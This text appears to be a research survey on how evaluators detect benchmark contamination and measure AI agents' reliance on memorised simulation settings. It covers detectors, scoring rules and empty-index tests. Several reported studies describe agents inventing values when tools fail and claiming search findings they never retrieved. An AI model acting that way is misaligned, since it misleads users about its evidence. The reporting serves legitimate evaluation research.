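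Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested how well each detector distinguished these questions from the other half. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen seen question a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. AUROC is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect separation.

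They then applied reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, using only questions from outside the benchmarks.

| Average over six benchmarks (%) | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of LiRA | 89.13 | 80.14 |
| AUROC of three simpler likelihood tests | 70 to 75 | 52 to 61 |
| Accuracy of the contaminated model | 47.23 | 45.55 |
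| Accuracy of a model without contamination | 38.41 | 40.53 |

After reinforcement learning, the simpler detection tests performed much closer to guessing, but most of the score inflation remained. Contamination initially added 8.82 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points were left afterwards, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same training, the difference is 45.55 − 40.53 = 5.02 points.

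The researchers traced the loss of evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. With clipping, the AUROC of the loss-based test fell from 75.48 to 61.26 per cent. Without it, the AUROC fell only to 73.28 per cent. Further ordinary training on clean examples did not hide the contamination, so additional training alone does not explain the effect.

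In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and contaminated them in the last step of training. One model's average accuracy rose from 48.38 to 60.14 per cent, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. LiRA averaged 58.74 per cent on the three smaller models and 65.55 per cent on the largest. Training on half the questions had also raised the models' confidence on the other half, which removed the contrast the detectors rely on.

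These models had at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers chose how to contaminate them, so the numbers may not apply to the largest commercial models. Newer detectors have also regained some of the lost accuracy. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a model to solve a problem and then to solve it a different way. If its uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern both times, they take this as a sign that the problem appeared in reinforcement learning. Their method improved a measure equivalent to AUROC by up to 30 per cent, while older methods performed close to chance. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the model's internal layers instead and also report better results than output-based methods.

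Neither approach suits parameter questions very well. Tao and colleagues' method depends on problems having several routes to a solution, but a model that twice gives 0.001 picoseconds as the GROMACS default may do so because that is the correct answer.

### Audits without access to probabilities

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities that likelihood tests need. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed an audit that uses only the text a model produces. They cut off a passage at a chosen point and have the model supply the next fragment, once with related passages placed in front and once without. The related passages tend to help when the text is unfamiliar, but when the model has memorised it, they more often turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. An audit of 100 documents, with 16 positions in each, takes at most 3,200 queries.

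On 11 open models with known training data, the audit separated datasets the models had seen from those they had not with an average AUC of 0.952, where 0.5 is chance. It tests whole datasets because tests on single documents perform close to chance on pretraining data. Models usually process each document only about once, and seen and unseen documents overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so differences in style or subject may account for some of the separation.

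The audit worked poorly on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the passage, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that should have scored as familiar scored close to datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict very common text so well that extra passages seldom change the prediction. If so, the audit is least sensitive to the most widely repeated material, which includes popular default values.

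### Measuring what exposure does to a score

Even a reliable detector wouldn't show how much exposure affected a model's score, because a model may be exposed to a question without scoring any better on it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) therefore assigns exposure experimentally, as a medical trial assigns a treatment.

Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one value missing. In the Python tasks, this was typically a threshold, limit or rank. An invented registry linked each task's code name to one of four possible values, and nothing in the task indicated which. A model without access to the registry could only guess, with a 25 per cent chance of success. Singh then trained two versions of each model. Version A learned the registry entries for half the tasks and version B learned the rest. The effect of exposure is the average, over all tasks, of

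accuracy of the version that saw the entry − accuracy of the version that did not.

Both versions attempt every task, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points on database queries and 7.20 on Python tasks. For Gemma 4 31B, the gains were 10.66 and 4.26 points, respectively. The effect persisted when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and it was still 2.80 to 5.60 points when Singh renamed the fields or tables in them.

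LeakScale is closer to parameter questions than most contamination experiments, because its models had to recall arbitrary technical values attached to named tasks. It shows that such recall can raise a score even when the question no longer looks like the training example. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to real defaults. The highest accuracy after exposure was only 35.67 per cent, so the models had not learned most entries reliably. A well-known default also has a meaningful context and appears in many documents, which should make it easier to recall than a value linked to a meaningless code. Singh warns that the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary contamination from the web.

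The method also can't measure how much exposure to a particular default contributes to an existing model's score. That would require a second version of the model trained without that value. Researchers can train such pairs, as Wei and colleagues did with smaller models, but nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can retrain it without the GROMACS manual.

### Values with no single source

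No exposure detector works in every case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. Memorised defaults pose a more basic problem, because most detectors are designed to check whether a model has seen a particular item.

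The cavity's time step has no such item, because the value appears in many documents unconnected with the benchmark. Deleting any one of them from the training data would barely affect the model's recall. An auditor could test each document separately and find no convincing evidence of exposure to any of them, even if the model gave the correct value every time.

Likelihood tests are also hard to interpret when the auditor applies them to the answer itself, because a high probability for "0.005 seconds" may come from recall or from derivation. To tell which, the auditor would need a comparable value that the model had never seen, and a famous default has no such counterpart. An unfamiliar setting from another program would differ in difficulty as well as in exposure.

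Evaluators would also learn little from a positive result, since they can safely assume that a large model has processed the documentation of popular software. They have to change the test conditions to find out how much an agent's score depends on its memory of that documentation.

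## How answer keys and scoring rules reward the usual value

A memorised default raises a score only if the benchmark counts it as correct. Many benchmarks do, because their reference values come from the same public calculations and tutorials that made those values common. Some scoring rules can even give a model credit for a setting it never mentioned.

### A benchmark of VASP settings

VASP reads its settings from a text file called INCAR. In VASP Wiki's *INCAR*, VASP's developers recommend the default values to users who are unsure, but they also warn that this file is the main source of errors and false results. *INCARBench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can write it. The benchmark covered 48 materials from 16 families, including metals, oxides and battery materials, with four tasks for each: a calculation with fixed atoms, a structure relaxation, and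 two kinds of calculation of the electrons' energy levels. It tested 19 model configurations on the resulting 192 cases. Some configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

The reference files come from Materials Project records. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that several different files may be scientifically reasonable, so they call the reference a standard target and not the only correct answer. The scores still measure agreement with that target. Semantic settings determine the physics of the calculation. One of them is ISPIN, which controls whether electrons of opposite spin can behave differently. Policy settings are numerical choices such as the energy cutoff, which VASP calls ENCUT. The scores are

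semantic score = (1/|S|) × Σ I(aₚ = rₚ), summed over the settings p in S,

policy score = (1/|Q|) × Σ I(dₚ(aₚ, rₚ) ≤ tₚ), summed over the settings p in Q,

overall score = (semantic score + policy score) / 2.

S and Q are the sets of semantic and policy settings. For each setting p, aₚ is the model's value, rₚ is the reference value, dₚ measures the difference between them, and tₚ is the tolerance. I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A semantic setting has to match the reference value exactly, while a policy setting only has to be within the tolerance.

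GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 84.7 per cent, and the weakest model was more than 25 percentage points behind. Nearly all models scored much lower on a third, stricter measure, task-critical correctness, which counts a case as passed only if every group of settings that could invalidate the calculation is right. Shao and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that models struggle to coordinate settings, but some of the drop comes simply from requiring every group to be right. With four such groups per case, a model that got each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of cases.

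Qwen3.6+ without reasoning and both versions of Kimi K2.5 did much better on policy settings than on semantic ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that such models reproduce common patterns of settings better than they capture the physical purpose of the calculation. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on semantic settings.

Recall would explain the first pattern, but the study did not test for memorisation, and the gap could have other causes. The policy score is more lenient because it allows tolerances. A low policy score is also ambiguous, since a model may have chosen sound numerical settings that differ from the Materials Project's. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off came third of the 19 configurations, which is perhaps more suggestive of recall. A model can evidently do well on this benchmark without writing out a derivation, although it may still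 have derived the answer internally.

### Credit for a setting the model left out

If a model omits a setting that has a documented default, INCARBench fills in the default before scoring. In an invented example, the task is to relax magnesium oxide, the benchmark scores only four settings, and the model returns an empty file.

| Setting | What it controls | Group | Reference | Filled-in default | Credit |
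|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISPIN | Separate treatment of the two electron spins | Semantic | 2 (on) | 1 (off) | No |
| LDAU | A correction for strongly interacting electrons | Semantic | Off | Off | Yes |
| NELM | Maximum number of steps in solving for the electrons | Policy | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| ENCUT | Energy cutoff | Policy | 520 eV | 400 eV | No |

Omitting a parameter earns credit whenever the reference value matches the software's default. The reference for ISPIN follows Materials Project's *Calculation Details*, under which every calculation runs with spin polarisation on. Kumagai Group's *Tutorial* lists VASP's default as off, so a model that omits ISPIN loses a mark. The default for NELM is 60, according to VASP Wiki's *Vaspwiki standards*, and the reference in this example is also 60. The empty file gets half of each group right and scores 50 per cent overall.

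The rule is reasonable for judging the file. VASP would fill in the same values, so leaving out NELM produces the same calculation as writing "NELM = 60", and an experienced user might well leave it out. The rule is much less suitable for measuring the model's knowledge, because the file looks the same whether the model selected the default as appropriate or failed to address the setting at all. In the second case, it gets the mark without even recalling the value.

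An evaluator could measure this effect by scoring an empty file on every case. A second useful baseline would be one standard file submitted for all 48 materials, which would show how much convention alone can earn. If a baseline scores B and a model scores M, the model's share of the remaining marks is

(M − B) / (1 − B).

With the invented baseline of 50 per cent, GPT-5.4's score of 84.7 per cent would become 34.7 / 50 = 69 per cent. The true baseline for INCARBench could be higher or lower. Both baselines would be easy to compute, because the benchmark's data is public and neither requires a language model.

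INCARBench also has 576 repair tasks, in which a model must correct an existing file. A third of these files contain no mistake, to test whether models leave valid settings alone. A model that returned every file unchanged would get that third right. Shao and colleagues report separate rates for preserving correct settings and fixing wrong ones, and most models were better at preserving.

### One convention among several

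The Materials Project uses a cutoff of 520 electronvolts for every material in its main set of calculations. Ong explains in *Parameters and Convergence* that this is 1.3 times the highest cutoff recommended for any of the element data files the project uses. Using one value makes the energies of different materials comparable. The tutorial on magnesium oxide gives magnesium a recommended cutoff (ENMAX) of 200 electronvolts, so an agent that applied the 1.3 rule to pure magnesium would get 260. That is half the reference value, though it could be adequate for a study of magnesium alone. An agent that remembered 520 would match the key for every material.

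Even the Materials Project does not always use a cutoff of 520 electronvolts. Its *Parameters and Convergence* gives 680 electronvolts for another of its protocols. A tolerance of 10 per cent around either value excludes the other. An agent cannot work out from the material which protocol the answer key follows, so it has to guess unless the question names one.

Both conventions are easy to find. A reply in the forum thread *Inquiry Regarding Computational Parameter Settings in the MP Database* explains that pymatgen, a public Python package, defines all of the Materials Project's input settings. A benchmark built on Materials Project records therefore has derivative contamination, because the main patterns in its answer key were public before anyone wrote the questions.

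The tolerance also affects whether default or tested values are marked correct. A tolerance of 10 per cent rejects both the software default for magnesium oxide, 400 electronvolts, and the value of 450 from the hypothetical convergence test. At 15 per cent the grader accepts the tested value but rejects the default, and at 25 per cent it accepts both. An evaluator who picks a round tolerance without checking it against the default may unintentionally decide whether a recalled answer is marked correct.

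A symmetric tolerance also treats errors in both directions alike, although their consequences differ. A cutoff that is too high wastes computing time, while one that is too low makes the result less accurate. The reverse is true of a time step. Some settings also vary by powers of ten, such as EDIFF, the change in energy below which VASP stops refining its solution for the electrons. If the reference is 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, a 10 per cent tolerance rejects the stricter 10⁻⁶. INCARBench can avoid some of these problems because it has a separate comparison rule for each policy setting.

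### When a better choice loses marks

Scoring the result of a simulation instead of its settings seems to avoid the problem. FoamBench, the part of *CFDLLMBench* that consists mainly of varied OpenFOAM tutorials, works this way. The grader runs the agent's simulation and compares the resulting fields, such as velocity and pressure, with those of a reference simulation. The error is

NMSE = 100 × Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²,

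where y is a reference value and ŷ the agent's value at the same point. An error of up to 10 per cent counts as accurate.

In practice this method still favours the tutorial's settings. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, ran general-purpose coding agents on FoamBench and published their prompt. The prompt tells the agent to keep the tutorial's value for anything the task does not mention. The agent must not refine the grid just because it looks too coarse, since a different grid produces fields that do not line up with the reference, and the case fails. An engineer who suspected that a grid was too coarse would run a convergence test with finer ones, but doing so on this benchmark could turn a pass into a fail.

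FoamBench also gives the agent the time step, so that results can be compared at the same moments. It therefore doesn't test whether an agent can choose the time step.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model, the agent passed 80.9 per cent of the cases without tutorials, 92.7 per cent when it could open them and 96.4 per cent when it had to read the relevant one. Shi and Zhang attribute the gain to missing domain knowledge. Part of it may instead come from copying, because the reference cases are taken from the tutorials, and an agent that copies a tutorial reproduces many of the choices in the key. On SimBench, a benchmark for a different simulator, compulsory tutorials added only 6.7 points. Shi and Zhang say this is because SimBench is harder for reasons other than missing syntax, which is also plausible. Each figure comes from a single run. In some of the failures Shi and Zhang list,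 the agent trusted the tutorial too much and missed a condition implied by the task.

The agent in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* also started from tutorials. It completed all nine tutorial-based cases and matched the references closely. On four cases of flow past an obstacle, however, two of its grids did not represent the obstacle at all, and a third was the copied grid for the off-centre cylinder. *CFDLLMBench* includes 16 cases that experts designed to be unlike the tutorials, which should reveal this kind of weakness. In the original 2025 tests, the best system passed 34 per cent of the tutorial cases and 25 per cent of these 16, but that gap amounts to only one or two of the 16 cases, so it is weak evidence either way.

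Testing on tutorials goes back to early OpenFOAM agents. *OpenFOAMGPT* (Pandey, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used six tutorial cases. Without retrieval, the lid-driven cavity was the only case that all three models could set up. It is both the most familiar and the simplest of the six, so recall or ease could explain the result equally well. With a retrieval index built from descriptions of OpenFOAM's tutorials, the agent set up all six cases. This was a reasonable early demonstration, but it could not show how the agent would handle a problem with no tutorial.

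Pandey and colleagues also changed some conditions, such as doubling the lid's speed to 2 metres per second. Their agent handled every change when it used OpenAI's o1-preview. But the prompts stated the new values, so in most of these tasks the agent only had to put a given number in the right place. The harder part of the cavity task would have been noticing that a faster lid calls for a shorter time step. The published results show only whether the task succeeded, not whether the agent shortened the time step.

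The choice of reference result matters as well. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Materials Computation*, present VASP Agent and a benchmark of 80 calculations. The benchmark scores calculated quantities, and its references come from several kinds of source. For band gaps, which describe how much energy an electron needs to move freely through a material, the reference is an experimental measurement where one exists. The score for each material is proportional to

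min(|E|, |R|) / max(|E|, |R|),

where E is the calculated gap and R the reference. Silicon's measured gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, but the most common approximation in such calculations, PBE, gives about 0.6. An agent that used PBE out of habit would get roughly 0.6 / 1.1 = 55 per cent of the marks. One that recognised the problem and chose a more expensive hybrid method could get nearly all of them. With an experimental reference, the scoring can reward an agent for departing from the usual choice.

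For reactions on metal surfaces, by contrast, Xia and colleagues calculated the reference energies themselves, using the PBE functional with a standard correction for weak attraction between molecules and a cutoff of 450 electronvolts. They treat these results as the ground truth, and an energy that differs from them by more than 10 per cent scores nothing. An agent might have good physical reasons to prefer another approximation, but it would lose marks if its answer fell outside that margin, even if it were closer to experiment. A key based on conventional settings can therefore penalise judgement even when the settings themselves are not scored.

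Xia and colleagues' results also show that completing a calculation is weak evidence that its answer is correct. Their agent framework raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 66.46 to 97.92 per cent and its accuracy from 45.74 to 73.07 per cent. On the reaction calculations, models with the framework completed many more tasks, but accuracy remained low.

### One guess or ten attempts

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) grades a model's chosen setting by its simulation output rather than against a fixed key, and takes its reference from a systematic scan rather than from convention. The main results cover 11 physics simulators. In each task, a model chooses one setting, such as the grid resolution, to reach a stated accuracy with the least computation. The researchers first tried a series of values to find one that was accurate enough and needed little computation. The grader accepts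 any value whose output is close enough to the output from that scan.

Accuracy alone would reward excessive caution, because a very fine grid nearly always passes. Cao and colleagues therefore also calculate efficiency,

E = S × (reference cost / model's cost),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the cheapest adequate grid costs 100 units and the model's choice costs 400, its efficiency is 0.25.

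The models either made a single choice from prior knowledge or had up to ten attempts, with feedback from the simulator after each.

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, range across five models | 45 to 62% | 66 to 81% |
| Average success, low accuracy target | 64% | 73% |
| Average success, high accuracy target | 39% | 71% |
| Typical efficiency | 0.16 to 0.52 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
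| Cost used as the reference | The cheapest adequate value found | The whole scan |

Feedback made only a modest difference when the target was loose. With a strict target, most single guesses failed, and the extra attempts raised success on matched tasks by about 30 percentage points. A familiar value is often close enough to meet a loose target, so recall has more chances to succeed on benchmarks that use them.

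The efficiency figures in the two columns use different references, so they are not directly comparable. After a single guess, successful models typically used two to six times the necessary computing. With ten attempts, they typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as the complete scan, which needs no language model. The averages exclude computing wasted on failed tasks.

A model can succeed on its first attempt by reasoning from the problem description as well as by recall, so first-attempt success doesn't measure recall alone. But the pattern across settings suggests that familiarity helps. Models' first guesses were relatively good for grid resolution and stopping tolerances, which appear in many simulators, while results varied most for settings specific to one solver. Feedback also improved results most for those solver-specific settings, by 28 points. For grid resolution, the models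 often found a value that worked but was wastefully fine, as one would expect if they recalled a safe value and didn't adapt it to the target.

Cao and colleagues also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples of earlier runs on five of the simulators. The examples raised the success of its first guesses by 17 to 29 per cent, but made it perform worse when it had several attempts. It stayed close to the values it had seen. A default remembered from training could have the same effect on an agent's search, although the experiment tested only values in the prompt. Changing GPT-5's reasoning effort had no significant overall effect.

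These models are now old, and newer ones would probably guess better. But the design keeps its advantage with any model, because it scores a remembered value by how well the value works.

### Questions that resist recall

Coupled settings are harder to recall than single ones because the right value of one depends on the others. Xia and colleagues found that models often got such combinations wrong. In VASP, for example, IBRION selects the method for moving the atoms, and the meaning of another setting, POTIM, depends on that choice. In INCARBench, errors also clustered on materials that needed several special settings at once, such as magnetic materials and some transition-metal oxides. But Pymatgen supplies whole sets of compatible settings, and a model could memorise a set as easily as a single value. A question about coupled settings therefore tests more than recall only if the right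 combination depends on details in the question.

A stated accuracy target is one such detail. Ong reports that the Materials Project's settings generally give well-converged structures, but recommends tighter ones for users who go on to calculate elastic constants or atomic vibrations. The same default can be right for one purpose and inadequate for another. An agent asked only for "a suitable cutoff" doesn't know the purpose, which encourages it to give the conventional answer. If it is asked for the energy difference between two structures to within 1 millielectronvolt per atom, it can test its choice against that target.

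The evaluator can then check the answer by running it, but a completed run isn't enough, since default settings usually run. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang saw gaps of roughly 20 percentage points between success as judged by a language model and success as measured by comparing the fields numerically. *CFDLLMBench* uses a better check for its Python programming tasks, in which the grader refines the grid and the time step and requires the error to shrink. For a parameter question, the evaluator could compare the agent's result with a single, much finer calculation and limit the amount of computation allowed, so that the agent can't pass by choosing the settings that need the most computation.

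A remembered default could still pass such a check, and rightly, because it would meet the stated need. If the evaluator wants evidence that the model derived its answer, the simplest precaution is to score the usual values first and discard every question where one is marked correct.

INCARBench tests coupled settings without running any simulations, while SimulCost runs simulations but varies one setting at a time. Combining the two approaches is hard mostly because of the computing time. With 20 candidate values per setting, an exhaustive scan of three settings takes 20³ = 8,000 simulations. Xia and colleagues put a single reaction calculation at 36 to 72 hours on a 28-core computer. Checking a number against an answer key takes almost no time, which helps explain why so many benchmarks still do it.

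## Closed-book and empty-index tests

An evaluator can estimate how much an agent depends on its documents by removing them and asking the same questions again. A closed-book test removes retrieval and every other tool, and puts the questions directly to the base model. An empty-index test runs the agent unchanged, so it can still search, but its index holds no documents.

### What each test changes

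| | Normal run | Empty-index test | Closed-book test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's own | The agent's own | A new prompt that doesn't mention searching |
| Search tool | Returns passages | Finds nothing | Absent |
| Calculator, code, simulator | Available | Available | Absent |
| Step limit | The agent's own | The agent's own | Usually a single reply |
| Documents | All | None | None |

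The closed-book test is easier to run, because it needs only the questions and the model. In the LiveBrowseComp study, MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5 per cent of the web-research tasks in BrowseComp with all tools removed, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between memory and tools, also begins with a closed-book test. It records each model's answer under three phrasings before the model sees any tool output.

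For an agent, though, a closed-book test takes away tools as well as documents, and it changes the instructions. Suppose an agent answers 78 of 100 parameter questions correctly in normal use and its base model answers 50 in a closed-book test. Some of the lost answers may have needed a manual, and others the calculator that divides 0.1 by 32 or the simulator that runs a convergence test. The new instructions can also raise the score, because a model that no longer has to rely on retrieved evidence may be more likely to answer from memory. The closed-book score is therefore a poor baseline for the agent, although it is a good measure of what the base model can do alone.

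The empty-index test avoids this problem by changing only the documents. It requires an index that the evaluator controls, so it can't be run on live web search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents because evaluators can't isolate what retrieval contributes when commercial search services change over time and their contents are hidden.

### Running an agent on an empty index

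The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix everything except the documents, and write it down: the model version, instructions, tool descriptions, sampling settings, passages per search and step limit. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, gives a suitable level of detail. Its standard agent has one search tool, which returns five passages of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), and it can make at most 100 tool calls.
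2. Build a second index with the same software and settings, and add no documents. Search it for phrases that appear in the full index to confirm that it returns nothing.
3. Decide what the search tool sends back when it finds nothing, and keep that message the same throughout.
4. Close every other route by which the documents could reach the agent.
5. Run both versions on every question, several times if possible, and start each run from a clean state. Retry technical failures by the same rule in both conditions.
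6. Record each result as correct, wrong, refused or unanswered, together with the number of searches.

The third step matters because agents respond differently depending on how a failure is presented. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could not have known, from fictional company systems, and made every tool call fail. Under the researchers' standard prompt, the model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error. It did so in 8.1 per cent of cases when the tool reported success but returned an empty result, and in 45.3 per cent when the word "redacted" replaced the value. An empty-index test should normally return whatever the search software returns when no document matches, which is often a successful but empty list. An error message would suggest to the agent that the search tool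 had broken, and a hint would act as a new instruction.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. A search service may keep copies of pages it has already fetched, as Tavily does, and an agent may save notes or files from earlier runs. Some scaffolds search the web when the local index returns nothing. Prompts can also contain documents, so Kumar's OpenFOAM agent would still have the reference notes if its index were empty.

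*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes an agent that sets up heat-flow simulations and can receive information by several routes. The agent can query a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about materials, past runs and known problems. In the best configuration, the software also copies the three most similar past runs into the prompt before the agent starts work, so disabling only the query tool would leave those examples in place. The system also has nine warning rules, one of which reacts to a time step that is very large for the grid. These rules are program code, so emptying the graph would not necessarily switch them off. Whether they should stay on depends on the claim being tested, because a warning isn't a document but still gives the agent information about the right setting.

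*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends running evaluations in an isolated environment and asks providers to release search queries, retrieved addresses and intermediate evidence. Commercial systems often return only a summary and a list of links, which makes leaks hard to find. An evaluator with a private index can check for leaks directly by adding a document about an invented solver with an arbitrary default, say 0.00731 seconds, to the full index before the normal run. If the agent gives that number during the empty-index run, it still has access to some copy of the documents.

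### When every search comes back empty

No published study appears to have tested parameter questions on an agent with an empty index or knowledge base. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, which used general-knowledge questions. It took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, two standard sets whose answers are in Wikipedia. Agents answered each question twice. In the first condition, they searched an index of 21 million passages. In one version of the second, every search returned an empty list, as it would with an empty index, while the instructions, the tool description and the limit of eight searches stayed the same.

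The researchers also tried other messages. Their main results use a short notice that the search found nothing reliable and that the index may lack the information. The table gives the Natural Questions results with that notice.

| Agent's base model | Correct, full index (%) | Correct, every search refused (%) | Abstained, every search refused (%) | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
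| Qwen3-32B | 35.8 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 17.1 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 | 36.6 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest score with the full index and gained the least from it. On about 12 per cent of the questions it never received a refusal, evidently because it answered without searching. The index helped it more on HotpotQA, where questions usually require facts from two articles, raising its score from 43.3 to 58.3 per cent.

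The wording had a large effect on some agents. Haiku abstained on 25.3 per cent of the Natural Questions items when it received the bare empty list, on 34.2 per cent with the explanation, and on 69.6 per cent when the message also suggested answering "unknown". An evaluator could make Haiku look more dependent on its documents by changing the message. Sonnet 5.5 abstained on at most 6.2 per cent under any of these messages. About a quarter of its runs with the explanation were not right, wrong or abstentions, apparently because they ended without a usable final answer. Those runs lower its accuracy but are not evidence about its memory.

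An agent's own account is not reliable evidence of what its searches found. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never abstained. In 72 per cent of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning included a supposed finding that it had never retrieved. In one case it wrote "I found out that" after four searches had returned nothing.

These results come from questions about people, places and works. The researchers excluded questions with purely numerical answers because numbers appear in too many unrelated passages, and that rule would have removed nearly every parameter question. The experiment is good evidence about how agents behave when searches return nothing, but it can't show how many simulation settings they remember.

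Adhikari and colleagues' study is closer in subject matter, because simulations need values such as a material's conductivity. They ran 50 tasks with and without the knowledge graph and scored how faithfully the agent used the correct material properties. The score was 0.796 without the graph and 0.926 in the best configuration with it. For three fictional materials, whose properties existed only in the graph, the score was 0.34 without the graph and 1.00 with it. The agent could evidently supply most properties of familiar materials without the graph. The comparison is not an empty-index test, because the best configuration also added past runs to the prompt.

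How much an agent's score falls without search depends heavily on the questions. *Aria* (2025) describes an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent needs the exact names of definitions in Lean's library, which are conventions, like software defaults. When the researchers disabled its search tool and had the base model recall the names, success fell from 69 to 61 per cent on one set of problems, but from 42.9 per cent to zero on a harder one. Search could likewise look almost unnecessary on a benchmark of popular GROMACS settings and essential on one about an obscure solver.

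### Refusals and the best-guess prompt

An agent's refusal to answer doesn't show whether its base model has memorised the answer. Many agents have instructions to use only what they retrieve, and an empty-index test keeps those instructions in place. If the agent follows them, its accuracy drops to zero, and retrieval seems to account for its entire score with the full index, however much the base model has memorised.

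In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with GPT-5 mini. Their system retrieves passages and has the model write an answer from them. In the first closed-book condition, they kept the usual prompt, which forbids using internal knowledge, but left the space for passages empty. In the second, they asked the model to answer from its own knowledge.

| Benchmark | Usual prompt, no passages | Best-guess prompt | Full system |
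|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| LOONG level 1 (one fact from a company filing) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| LOONG level 2 (comparisons between companies) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| BrowseComp+ (web puzzles) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The second column shows that the model could answer two thirds of the KILT questions without retrieval, but almost none of the questions in the other three benchmarks. In the first column, the model was instructed to withhold such answers, so that column alone would suggest that all four benchmarks depend entirely on retrieval.

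The same instruction did not stop the model from using its memory when it had some passages to read. For 34 of the 100 KILT questions, the full system answered correctly although the search had missed part of the required evidence. In 8 of those cases the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supplied it from memory. With an empty context, it had produced no such answers. An empty-index test can therefore underestimate how much recall contributes in normal use, because finding nothing is an unusually clear signal to refuse.

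Chen and colleagues describe the second prompt as an instruction to always guess, but it also includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know. That probably explains the very low score on LOONG level 2. Many questions at that level list the companies to be compared, up to nine, and a random choice among nine would be right 11 per cent of the time. A prompt that didn't allow refusal would give a higher score, partly through lucky guesses. Prompts that allow refusal are better for estimating what a model knows, and prompts that forbid it are better for estimating what the model could score.

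Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, asked models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the retrieved documents lacked the answer. On such questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave that reply 44 per cent of the time, a wrong answer 54 per cent and the right answer only 2 per cent. The models that ignored the instruction were mostly inventing answers. These results are only limited evidence that refusals conceal little recall, because the instruction discouraged answers from memory and the questions, on which the search had failed, may have been unusually obscure. Recall has also become much stronger since then, as the results for Opus 5.5 show.

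An evaluator should count refusals as not correct when computing accuracy, and report the number of refusals beside it. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) separately scores whether the agent had enough knowledge (from search or memory), how well it used that knowledge, and whether it refused when it should have. If many empty-index runs end in refusal, the evaluator can put the same questions to the base model with a best-guess prompt. The two scores then give a range. Adding "give your best guess" to the agent's instructions only in the empty-index run would be a mistake, because that run would then differ from the run with documents in more than the documents.

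### Two measures

The usual measures come from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. The first is accuracy without context, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no documents. They call it leakage error, and they want it to be low in a benchmark of retrieval. The second, answerability accuracy, is

accuracy with the correct documents − accuracy without context.

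For the first term, the evaluator skips the search and puts the supporting documents directly into the prompt. The difference between this accuracy and the accuracy without documents indicates how much a perfect search could add. Retrieval gain instead uses the accuracy that the agent reaches with its own searches. If an agent answers 61 questions out of 100 without documents, 78 with its index and 90 with the correct passages, then good evidence could add 29 points, and the agent's own searches add 17 of them. The other 12 are lost because the agent doesn't find the right passage or loses track of it among others.

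Accuracy with the correct documents isn't always an upper limit. On LOONG level 2, Chen and colleagues' model scored 0.47 when given the complete company filings and 0.63 when given selected passages from them. The relevant filings for a typical question ran to about 87,000 tokens, which was apparently too much for the model to use well. Software manuals can be just as long, so an evaluator should supply the relevant page rather than the whole manual.

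### A worked example with 100 questions

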